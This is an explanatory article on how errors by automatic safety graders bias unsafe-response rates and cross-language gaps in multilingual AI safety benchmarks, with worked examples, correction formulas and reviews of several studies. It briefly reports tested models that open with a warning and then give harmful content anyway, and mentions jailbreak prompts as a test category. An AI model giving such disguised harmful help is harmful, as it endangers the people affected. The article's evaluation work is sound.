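# Grader errors in cross-language comparisons of unsafe-response rates, and how to correct them

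## What an unsafe-response rate measures when the grader makes mistakes

A multilingual safety benchmark measures how often a language model gives harmful answers in each of several languages. Researchers write prompts, many of which ask for help with something dangerous or illegal, translate them into each language, and collect the model's responses. There are usually too many responses for people to read, so an automatic system, the grader, labels each one safe or unsafe. The grader may be a guard model (a language model trained for content moderation), a general-purpose language model given written instructions, or a set of simple rules that search for refusal phrases. The unsafe-response rate is the percentage of responses that the grader labels unsafe, and the results table shows one rate per language.

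Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran the whole procedure on a laptop in about two hours. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then sent the originals and translations to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, graded the responses. On the 75 prompts per language that Gaikwad kept for the results, the grader flagged no English responses and five to eight responses in each other language (6.7% to 10.7%).

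Bigger projects follow the same plan. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers South Asian languages and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade more than 60,000 responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. The institutes had both a language model and people label the responses, and used the human label in the published rate where the two disagreed. Having people label every response is too expensive for most benchmarks, so their percentages depend on the grader as well as on the model. Gaikwad acknowledges that the highest Yoruba figure, 24% on a subset of 25 prompts, rests on six flagged responses that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

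### Counting the grader's errors

To count a grader's mistakes, one compares its labels with reference labels, usually those that competent human annotators in the language give to the same responses. Human annotators can be wrong too. Vij and colleagues found that annotators occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, a study of Chinese-language safety grading, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a third label, "disputed", for responses without a stable verdict, and compute the unsafe-response rate only over the rest. The true rate, written θ (theta), is therefore only the share of responses that the human reference would call unsafe. The apparent rate, written p, is the share that the grader calls unsafe.

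In a hypothetical example, a model has given 1,000 responses in language A, and annotators would call 50 of them unsafe, a true rate of 5%. Comparing the grader's label with the human reference label for each response gives four counts.

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference: unsafe | 45 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 50 |
| Human reference: safe | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (passed) | 950 |
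| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Each row yields one measure of the grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe responses that it passes, here 931 of 950, or 98%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.88. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate, so its flags don't help tell them apart.

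This section treats "unsafe" as the positive class, the outcome the grader is trying to detect. Much of the statistical work on language-model graders concerns accuracy and treats "correct" as the positive class. Using a formula from that work requires swapping sensitivity and specificity if an unsafe answer counts as incorrect. The swap doesn't change J, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out.

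### From the counts to the equation

The 64 flags in the first column come from two places. Some are unsafe responses that the grader caught, and their number is the number of unsafe responses times the sensitivity. The others are false alarms, and their number is the number of safe responses times the share of safe responses that the grader wrongly flags, which is one minus the specificity. Add the two, divide by the total number of responses, and the result is the apparent rate:

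p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

For language A, the reported unsafe-response rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.019 = 0.064, or 6.4%, although the model answers unsafely 5% of the time.

This step requires no assumptions about languages or models. The equation holds exactly if it uses the grader's actual sensitivity and specificity on the given set of responses. Assumptions become necessary when someone measures these two rates on one set of responses and uses them for another.

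Collecting the terms in θ gives a form that is easier to read:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

Plotted against the true rate, the apparent rate is a straight line. The line's intercept is the false-alarm rate, so a model that never answered unsafely in language A would still have an apparent rate of 2%. Its slope is J, as Collot and colleagues show, so each extra percentage point of true rate adds only 0.88 points to the apparent rate. The intercept and slope are both properties of the grader, and if they differ between two languages, equal true rates will produce unequal apparent rates.

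### Too high when unsafe answers are rare, too low when they are common

A false alarm pushes the apparent rate up and a missed unsafe response pulls it down. The error in the reported figure is the difference between them:

p − θ = (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)θ

In language A there are 19 false alarms and 5 misses, a surplus of 14 per 1,000, and hence an apparent rate 1.4 points too high. As the true rate rises there are fewer safe responses to flag by mistake and more unsafe ones to miss, until the two kinds of error cancel. Setting the difference to zero and solving for θ gives the crossing point:

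θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

The apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below this crossover point, and too low when the true rate is above it. For the grader in language A, the crossover point is 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%. The next table shows counts per 1,000 responses for this grader at different true rates.

| True rate | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
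| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 150 | 17 | 16.7% |
| 30% | 270 | 14 | 28.4% |
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 46.0% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same crossing point for accuracy. Their example grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so it overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above 75%. If "unsafe" replaces "incorrect", the grader has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the crossing point is an unsafe rate of 25%.

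Many models have unsafe-response rates well below such crossing points, at least on plain requests. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of undisguised risky queries, according to reference labels that strong models proposed and experts partly audited. The grader from language A would have reported 2.8% for the lowest of these rates and 4.9% for the highest. At the lowest rate, about seven in ten of its flags would have been false.

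At a true rate of 5%, there are 19 safe responses for every unsafe one, so the grader has 19 times as many chances to wrongly flag a safe response as to miss an unsafe one. Per 1,000 responses, lowering sensitivity by one percentage point removes 0.5 flags on average, while lowering specificity by one point adds 9.5. A guard model's specificity therefore matters more than its sensitivity for measuring the rate, though a developer who wants to block harmful answers will have different priorities.

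Collot and colleagues report counts for two graders on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which were safety violations, a true rate of 8.3%. The first grader caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, for an apparent rate of 19.6%. The second caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms, for an apparent rate of 11.6%. The first grader's apparent rate is further from the true rate, but its J is higher, 0.61 against 0.49. This can happen because J is the slope of the line, and the error at any one true rate also depends on where the line starts. Collot and colleagues recommend using J to choose a grader for comparing models, since a steeper line preserves more of the difference between them, but a grader with a high J can still give an inaccurate uncorrected rate.

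In Gaikwad's counts, Llama Guard flagged 35 of 375 responses (9.3%) across the five languages other than English. Even if all 375 were safe, a grader that wrongly flagged about one safe response in eleven would be expected to flag about that many. There is no evidence that this happened, but without human labels the counts cannot rule it out.

A very low apparent rate is more informative, because false alarms are part of p and so cannot exceed it. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4-mini as its grader, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00, the maximum, on the English prompts and on all four of the benchmark's languages combined. If that score means the grader flagged almost nothing, the grader raised almost no false alarms on those responses. It may still have missed some unsafe ones, and its false-alarm rate on other models' responses could differ.

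### Why a larger test set does not remove the error

Running more prompts reduces sampling uncertainty. A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those it could have used, and with another sample the grader would have flagged a somewhat different share of responses. This variation shrinks as the sample grows, and the flagged share converges on p, the probability that the grader flags a response. As Fiedler (2026) states in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the raw share of flagged responses estimates p, not the true unsafe-response rate θ, and the two are equal for every true rate only if the grader is perfect.

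Grading more responses narrows the confidence interval around the apparent rate but doesn't correct the grader's errors. In language A, where the apparent rate is 6.4% and the true rate is 5%, the usual 95% interval with 1,000 responses runs from about 4.9% to 7.9%, which just includes the true rate. With 10,000 responses and the same apparent rate, it runs from 5.9% to 6.9%, which excludes the true rate.

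Lee and colleagues checked this by simulating the grader with the 90% and 70% success rates. They drew test sets of 1,000 responses at 21 different true accuracies and repeated each setting 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but the interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies. Significance tests on raw flags have the same weakness. Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 that sampling alone would produce so large an excess of flags outside English. That makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out grader error.

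A validation sample, in which each response has both a grader label and a human reference label, makes it possible to correct for grader errors. We can use it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the equation for θ. This correction is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

### From disease screening to language-model graders

The name comes from epidemiology, where a medical test corresponds to the grader and the prevalence of a disease corresponds to the unsafe-response rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, argued that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustment. They also held that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which requires J to be above zero. The ideas behind the adjustment are older. Fiedler traces J to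 Charles Peirce in 1884 and William Youden in 1950, and Lee and colleagues cite a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross on misclassification in two-by-two tables.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through a case with numbers much like those of a safety benchmark. Of 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. This estimate is uncertain because the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, but the example shows that a test with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce more false positives than true ones.

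Researchers working on language-model graders adopted the method in late 2025 and 2026. Lee and colleagues proposed it for accuracy scores, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation, which it calls "the classical misclassification relationship". By April 2026, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) listed the Rogan-Gladen estimator among the existing ways to estimate a model's failure rate. In later applied work, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct how often GPT-5.4 judged two review comments to be similar. GPT-5.4's specificity on this task was 96.8%, so an apparent rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the analysis sets to zero.

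Adoption of the correction is more tentative in safety evaluation. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, and its grader flags too much. It therefore reports a rate adjusted for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but only as a secondary analysis beside the unadjusted rate. Fiedler writes that elsewhere it has become common to publish raw grader output without a correction or a confidence interval.

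## How unequal grader errors create, hide or reverse a gap between languages

Readers of a multilingual results table usually compare languages by subtracting one unsafe-response rate from another. Both rates contain grader errors, and whether these cancel in the subtraction depends on how similar the grader's sensitivity and specificity are in the two languages.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

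Suppose the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in languages A and B. Both apparent rates then lie on the same line, (1 − Sp) + J·θ, and subtracting one from the other removes the intercept:

p_B − p_A = J(θ_B − θ_A)

The apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by J. The grader from the earlier example has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the true rates are 5% in A and 12% in B, the apparent rates are 6.4% and 12.6%, so a true gap of 7 points appears as 6.2 points. The gap keeps its sign as long as J is positive, and if the true rates are equal, the expected apparent rates are equal too.

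Epidemiologists knew this result by the 1950s. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, a 1968 article on comparing disease rates between two populations, Gullen, Bearman and Johnson credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and coworkers. They found "some comfort" in it, because an investigator who knows nothing about the size of the errors can still treat the observed difference as conservative. But a smaller gap is harder to detect, so the comparison loses statistical power. With the grader above, detecting the difference between 5% and 12% takes about 43% more responses than it would with error-free human labels.

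Gullen and colleagues stated that the formula assumes the same error rates in both populations. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, define the term for an exposure (such as smoking), an outcome (such as a disease) and an imperfect measurement of the outcome. The error is non-differential if, once the true outcome is known, the exposure gives no further information about the measurement. Otherwise, it is differential. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* draws the same distinction, with non-differential error in the outcome meaning that exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to be misclassified.

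In a multilingual benchmark, language is the exposure, whether a response is truly unsafe is the outcome, and the grader's label is the measurement of that outcome. The grader's errors are non-differential if its sensitivity and specificity are each the same in both languages.

Even then, the gap shrinks only on average over many repetitions of the study. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, objected to the common claim that an observed association must be an underestimate if the errors are non-differential. They simulated studies in which the exposure was misclassified, running 10,000 trials for each combination of settings. With a true risk ratio of 1.5 and sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, the observed ratio averaged 1.28, but it exceeded 1.5 in 19% of trials and fell below 1 in 9%.

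When the errors are in the outcome, chance can also make the measured gap larger than the underlying one. If the model's underlying unsafe rates are 5% in A and 7% in B, the grader above shrinks the expected gap from 2 percentage points to about 1.8. With 1,000 responses per language, the measured gap will still exceed 2 points in about four out of ten repetitions of the comparison.

Jurek and colleagues also warn that published rules about bias towards zero assume exactly equal error rates, and that small departures can produce substantial bias in the other direction. In the language example, if the true rate is 5% in A and 6% in B, equal errors would reduce the apparent gap from 1 point to 0.88 points. If specificity in B is 99% instead of 98%, the apparent gap is −0.06 points, so a one-point difference in specificity is enough to remove the gap. Few benchmark authors could say that their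 grader's specificity in Bengali is within one point of its specificity in English.

### The general equation

To see what unequal errors do, imagine applying language A's error rates to the responses in language B. The grader would then flag (1 − Sp_A) + J_A·θ_B of them, which differs from A's apparent rate by J_A(θ_B − θ_A). Whatever remains of the apparent gap comes from the change in error rates between the two languages. Writing out that remainder gives

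p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ_B)(Sp_B − Sp_A)

The first term, J_A(θ_B − θ_A), is the apparent gap that equal errors would have produced, which is the true gap shrunk by a factor of J_A. The sensitivity term, θ_B(Se_B − Se_A), accounts for the additional unsafe responses the grader catches in B if its sensitivity is higher there, or misses if it is lower. It is multiplied by θ_B because only truly unsafe responses can contribute. The specificity term covers the safe responses, which are a share 1 − θ_B of the total. It has a minus sign because higher specificity in B means fewer false alarms and so a lower apparent rate.

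When unsafe answers are rare, differences in specificity therefore distort the measured gap far more than differences in sensitivity, just as specificity matters more than sensitivity for a single rate. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, similarly concluded from error levels in medical screening that false-positive rates, and especially the difference between the two groups' rates, cause most of the bias.

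The split into terms is partly a convention. An equally valid split uses B's error rates in the first term and weights the differences in sensitivity and specificity by A's true rate, which gives J_B(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_A(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ_A)(Sp_B − Sp_A). The total is the same, but the individual terms change when the true rates differ. The terms are therefore useful for seeing how a gap can arise, but less useful for supporting a statement such as "60% of this gap is grader error".

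Differential error can also arise when a grader treats each kind of response the same way in both languages, because the mix of safe responses can differ between them. VanderWeele and Li define their terms conditional on measured characteristics other than the exposure, and in a benchmark one such characteristic is the kind of safe response. Suppose that in every language the grader never flags a refusal but wrongly flags 20% of other safe responses. If 10% of the safe responses in language A are not refusals, the false-alarm rate there is 2%, a specificity of 98%. If the model refuses less cleanly in language B, and half of its safe responses there are rambling or off-topic answers, the false-alarm rate is 10%, a specificity of 90%.

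### Three ways to get the wrong gap

The next table varies only language B. Language A keeps its true rate of 5%, sensitivity of 90%, specificity of 98% and apparent rate of 6.4%. Gaps are B minus A, in percentage points.

| | Created gap | Hidden gap | Reversed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in B | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Sensitivity in B | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Specificity in B | 90% | 98.5% | 99% |
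| Apparent rate in B | 14.0% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| **True gap** | **0** | **+7.0** | **+7.0** |
| True gap × J_A | 0 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Sensitivity term | 0 | −5.8 | −7.2 |
| Specificity term | +7.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| **Apparent gap** | **+7.6** | **0.0** | **−1.9** |

Unequal grader errors can create a gap when the model behaves equally well in both languages. In this example, 50 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe in each language, and the grader catches 45 of them in both. But it also raises 19 false alarms in A and 95 in B, so it flags 64 responses in A and 140 in B. A reader of the results table would conclude that the model is more than twice as likely to answer unsafely in B.

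The usual significance test does not detect this problem. With 1,000 responses in each language, the ordinary 95% interval for the difference between 14.0% and 6.4% runs from about 5.0 to 10.2 percentage points, well above the true gap of zero. As with a single rate, a larger test set would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 10,000 responses per language, it would run from 6.8 to 8.4 points.

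The hidden gap is probably more worrying for safety, because nothing in the published table would prompt anyone to look further. The model gives 120 unsafe responses per 1,000 in B, more than double the number in A. The grader misses 70 of them and raises 13 false alarms, so it flags 63 responses in B, compared with 64 in A. A guard model would make errors like these if it recognised harmful content poorly in one language and passed whatever it didn't recognise.

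False alarms in the safer language can also hide a gap, even if sensitivity never falls as low as 42%. For example, a grader might have 90% sensitivity in both languages, but 90% specificity in the language where the true rate is 5% and 96% specificity in the language where it is 12%. The apparent rates would then be 14.0% and 14.3%.

In the reversed case, the grader's sensitivity in B drops to 30%, and B gets the better score even though the model is less safe in B. With 1,000 responses per language, the interval for the apparent gap of −1.9 points just reaches zero, so a careful author would call the languages indistinguishable. With 10,000, the interval runs from about −2.5 to −1.3, and the same author would confidently report that the model is safer in B.

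A similar reversal has occurred with real grades, though between models instead of languages. Fiedler compared two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark whose answer key supplies the true labels. Their true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw grades from the grader model, Mistral Large, showed a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. The grader's estimated J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. On the biology questions it was 0.09 and 0.38, so the grader was close to useless on Gemma's answers and moderately informative on Qwen's. Lee and colleagues infer more generally that some improvements reported in the literature may come from grading errors and not from better models.

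### Why equal accuracy does not protect the comparison

Benchmark papers often report that their grader agrees with human annotators on, for example, 95% of responses. Even if agreement is equally high in two languages, the measured gap between them can be wrong, because agreement depends on the total number of errors, while the error in each language's apparent rate depends on the number of false alarms minus the number of misses.

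In language A, the grader makes 24 errors per 1,000 responses, 5 misses and 19 false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.6%. If language B has the same true rate of 5% and the same number of errors, but all 24 are misses, the grader's sensitivity in B is 52% and its specificity is 100%. The grader then flags 64 responses in A, an apparent rate of 6.4%, and 26 in B, an apparent rate of 2.6%. The apparent rates differ by 3.8 points even though the true rate and the grader's accuracy are the same in both languages. If all 24 errors in B were false alarms instead, its apparent rate would be 7.4%.

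High accuracy in each language doesn't help much either when unsafe answers are rare. In all three cases in the table above, the grader is between 90% and 92% accurate in B.

How often a grader disagrees with human labels is a poor guide to whether it overstates or understates the unsafe-response rate. Vij and colleagues found that grader and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of their ten languages. If the true unsafe-response rate is 5% and a grader disagrees with the human labels on 5% of responses, the measured rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 0% if the grader missed every unsafe response and raised no false alarms, and 10% if all its errors were false alarms.

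Equal values of J are a better sign than equal accuracy, but they still allow a false gap. A grader with 96% sensitivity and 92% specificity in B has a J of 0.88, the same as in A. At a true rate of 5%, it flags 12.4% of responses in B, six points more than in A, because the lines relating the flagged rate to the true rate have the same slope but different starting points. Fiedler, who proposes the difference in J as a diagnostic for comparisons between models, treats a difference near zero as necessary but not sufficient for assuming that the grader's error rates are the same. Sensitivity and specificity both have to match, and readers can't check this if a benchmark reports only one summary figure per language.

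### Ratios of rates

Benchmark authors often describe a gap as a ratio: the model is "twice as likely" to answer unsafely in one language as in another. Ratios respond to grader errors differently from differences. With equal error rates, the intercept that cancels in a subtraction stays in both halves of the fraction:

p_B / p_A = (1 − Sp + J·θ_B) / (1 − Sp + J·θ_A)

False alarms add the same amount to both rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from record linkage, where researchers detect deaths or illnesses by matching people to official registers. With true event rates of 10% and 5%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, the true ratio of 2 appears as 1.46.

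If a grader has perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both languages, it raises no false alarms, and sensitivity cancels out of the ratio of the measured unsafe-response rates. If such a grader misses half of the unsafe responses in each language, the measured difference between the rates is half the true difference, but the ratio is unchanged. The ratio is therefore the more robust summary when specificity is very high and sensitivity is equal across languages, but it is fragile otherwise.

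The distortion is worst when the true rates are low. Moore and colleagues held sensitivity at 99% and specificity at 99.9%, far better than most graders achieve. A true ratio of 2 then appeared as 1.98 when the higher rate was 10%, but as 1.83 when it was 1%. With the 98% specificity of the grader in the language example, true rates of 0.5% and 1% appear as 2.4% and 2.9%, so the reported ratio is 1.18 even though the model is twice as unsafe in one language.

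When grader errors are unequal across languages, they can make the measured ratio of unsafe-response rates higher or lower than the true ratio. In the case where the errors create a gap, the measured ratio is 2.2 and the true ratio is 1. In the case where they reverse a gap, the measured ratio is 0.7 and the true ratio is 2.4.

Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated unequal sensitivity in studies that compare the odds of a positive test among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The true ratio of these odds was 0.1 or 0.2. With perfect specificity, the median estimate was about 9% too high when the test was more sensitive in vaccinated people (97.5% against 92.5%), and about 4% too low when the sensitivities were swapped. When they lowered specificity to 99% in both groups,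 the estimate was 8% to 38% too high in every scenario. A one-point loss of specificity in both groups could therefore bias the estimate more than a five-point difference in sensitivity between them.

### A test for gaps without validation

Most published gaps are reported without the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each language, so readers can't compute the true gap. Eusebi and colleagues note that when errors are unequal there are six unknowns (a true rate, a sensitivity and a specificity for each language), but the data provide only the two apparent rates. Readers can still ask how unequal the grader's errors would have to be to produce the whole gap if the model were equally safe in both languages.

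To do this, set both true rates to a common value θ. The shrunken true gap becomes zero and only the error terms are left:

p_B − p_A = θ(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ)(Sp_B − Sp_A)

If sensitivity is the same in both languages, the required shortfall in specificity is

Sp_A − Sp_B = (p_B − p_A) / (1 − θ)

The common rate θ is unknown, but when it is low it barely affects the required difference in specificity. For apparent rates of 6.4% and 14.0%, that difference is 7.6 points if the model never answers unsafely, 8.0 points if θ is 5% and 8.2 points if θ is 7%. As a rule of thumb, the specificity difference must be about as large as the apparent gap, or slightly larger.

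Differences in sensitivity can do little of the work here. If θ is 5% and sensitivity is 90% in A, then even perfect sensitivity in B would add only half a point to the gap, and the specificity shortfall would still have to be about 7.5 points. Solving the apparent-rate equation for B gives the specificity itself, for any sensitivity that the reader considers plausible:

Sp_B = 1 − (p_B − Se_B·θ) / (1 − θ)

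With θ at 5% and Se_B at 90%, this gives a specificity of 90%, the same value as in the example where grader errors create a gap. The remaining step is to judge whether a specificity that low is believable in the language concerned, ideally using human checks of the same grader.

VanderWeele and Li give a version of the test for ratios. For grader errors to fully explain an apparent ratio, either the ratio of the two sensitivities or the ratio of the two false-alarm rates must be at least as large as the apparent ratio. In the example of a created gap, the apparent ratio is about 2.2. Sensitivity is 90% in A and can't exceed 100% in B, so the sensitivity ratio is at most 1.1, and the false-alarm rate in B must be at least 2.2 times the rate in A. At a true rate of 5%, it has to be five times as high, 10% against 2%, because most of A's flags are correct and a higher false-alarm rate multiplies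 only the incorrect ones.

Their result also gives a lower bound on the true ratio. If neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate is more than 1.5 times as high in B as in A, the true ratio is at least 2.2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.5. This bound requires a defensible limit on how unequal the errors are, but no estimate of the true rates.

### Applying the test to a published gap

Gaikwad's small experiment is a useful example because it shows a clear gap and has no human labels. The grader was Llama-Guard-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. It flagged nothing in English, so the ratio test can't be used because the apparent ratio has a denominator of zero, but the difference test still works.

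The simplest assumption is that no response was unsafe in any language. Every flag is then a false alarm, so the specificity that would produce the reported count is one minus the flagged share. In the next table, the "standard" prompts are plain requests from HarmBench, and the "contextual" ones come with a passage of background text.

| Language | Flags, standard (of 50) | Flags, contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) | Specificity that would suffice |
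|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 | 93.3% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 | 90.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 | 90.7% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 | 89.3% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 | 89.3% |

Even if no response in any language were unsafe, a specificity of about 89% to 93% outside English would therefore be enough to produce the gap. The English result is compatible with a specificity as low as about 95%, because a 95% interval for zero flags in 75, calculated by the method Gaikwad uses for the subsets, extends to 4.9%.

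The requirement eases slightly if some responses were unsafe. If one response in each language was unsafe, and the grader missed the English one but caught the rest, specificity in the other five languages would have to be between 90.5% and 94.6%. The opposite explanation, in which specificity is perfect and differences in sensitivity produce the whole gap, is much less plausible. If the true unsafe rate in English matched the pooled 9.3% in the other languages, about seven English responses would have been unsafe, and the grader would have had to miss all of them.

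The five languages other than English had 11 flags on 250 standard prompts (4.4%) and 24 on 125 contextual prompts (19.2%). If these were all false alarms and the grader made them at the same rate on both types, the split would be about 23 and 12. So if all the flags are errors, the grader must be several times as likely to raise a false alarm on a response to a contextual prompt, and only outside English. This could happen if, for instance, the model's answers to longer translated prompts are more confused and harder to grade. The model could also actually behave unsafely more often on those prompts, and the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

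Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how many of the flagged responses are due to translation artefacts, "classifier noise", the model's limited training in these languages or cultural framing. Translation was partly checked by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed, which moved the rates by at most 2.4 points. There was no equivalent check on the grader, which Gaikwad says would need either the larger eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard or annotation by native speakers. The larger guard model would be the weaker check because it could share the smaller one's errors.

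Two of Gaikwad's other readings are harder to accept without that check. The note describes the experiment as an existence proof, but that requires at least one unsafe response that a competent reader has confirmed. It also says that the rates should be read as a lower bound, partly because earlier work found that English-centred guard models have much lower F1 scores on prompts fully localised to African languages. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so either misses or false alarms can lower it. Misses would make the reported rates too low, but false alarms would make them too high.

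The test shows that a grader with unremarkable-looking error rates could have produced Gaikwad's counts from a model that is equally safe in all six languages, but the counts are just as compatible with a model that is less safe outside English. Speakers of the five non-English languages could resolve much of the uncertainty by reading the 35 flagged responses. Finding out how many unsafe responses the grader missed would also require human labels on responses it passed, in English and the other languages.

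## What human checks show about grader errors in different languages

Human labels can show whether a grader's errors differ between languages, but multilingual studies often skip them in the languages where they matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers from a computational linguistics archive in which a language model grades text in multilingual or low-resource settings (those involving languages with few datasets and little text for training models). Twenty-three of the papers compared the grader with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. A grader for dialogue in five languages, for example, was compared with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, and three of those graded low-resource languages. Only four of the 33 papers concern safety or toxicity,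 and three of those did not check the grader directly.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

The government institutes in the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe checked the grader in each language. They sent up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). A third model, from a different family, graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators then labelled the responses and wrote their reasons wherever they disagreed with the grader.

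The grader's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, they differed in 5% or less. These rates are large compared with the gaps the institutes were trying to measure. On human labels, every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result, so the disagreement in Japanese was bigger than any language's distance from English. A ranking based on the grader's labels could have been quite different from one based on human labels.

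Disagreements most often involved responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. The grader rated these responses safe, so the errors count as misses. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named person. The model explained what a usable sample requires and recommended consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator thought its tone and detail helped the user go ahead.

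This pattern doesn't explain the ranking of languages, though. The institutes noticed models warning and then partly complying in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and three of those five had little disagreement. The mix of prompts also varied by language. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, but the Cantonese test had none, which may partly explain its low disagreement.

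Some of the errors may have been false alarms rather than misses. The Canadian institute's notes on Cantonese describe a grader that passed responses encouraging harmful ideas as long as they gave no detailed steps. The same grader failed to recognise that some private-looking information is deliberately public, a mistake more likely to produce false alarms. The comparison across languages combines both kinds of error in one discrepancy rate.

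### TukaBench and six African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller sample but more annotators. Three native speakers of each language independently labelled five models' responses to the same 50 harmful prompts in six languages, 1,500 responses in all. They labelled each response "refused", "jailbroken" (the model gave the harmful help) or "deflected" (it did neither, often because it had misunderstood the prompt). The majority label served as the reference. All three annotators chose different labels for 85 responses, 36 of them in Amharic, and the agreement figures exclude these.

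The benchmark's main grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used the same three definitions and agreed with the human majority in 57.0% of Amharic cases and 79.8% of Swahili cases. The latest version of the paper adds two newer graders, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
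| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Hausa | 69% | 76% | 74% |
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |

The newer graders agree with people more often than GPT-4.1 does in five of the languages and less often in Swahili. The gap in agreement between the best and worst languages falls from 23 points with GPT-4.1 to about 13 with either newer grader. The smaller gap is encouraging for comparisons between languages, but agreement is still low in all of them, and a grader can make different errors in two languages even when its agreement rates are similar.

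The agreement rates probably understate how well the graders count unsafe responses. If a grader chooses "refused" and the annotators choose "deflected", that counts as a disagreement but doesn't change the jailbroken rate. Annotators called 63% of the Amharic responses deflected, so much of the Amharic disagreement could be of this kind, though the agreement rates don't show how much.

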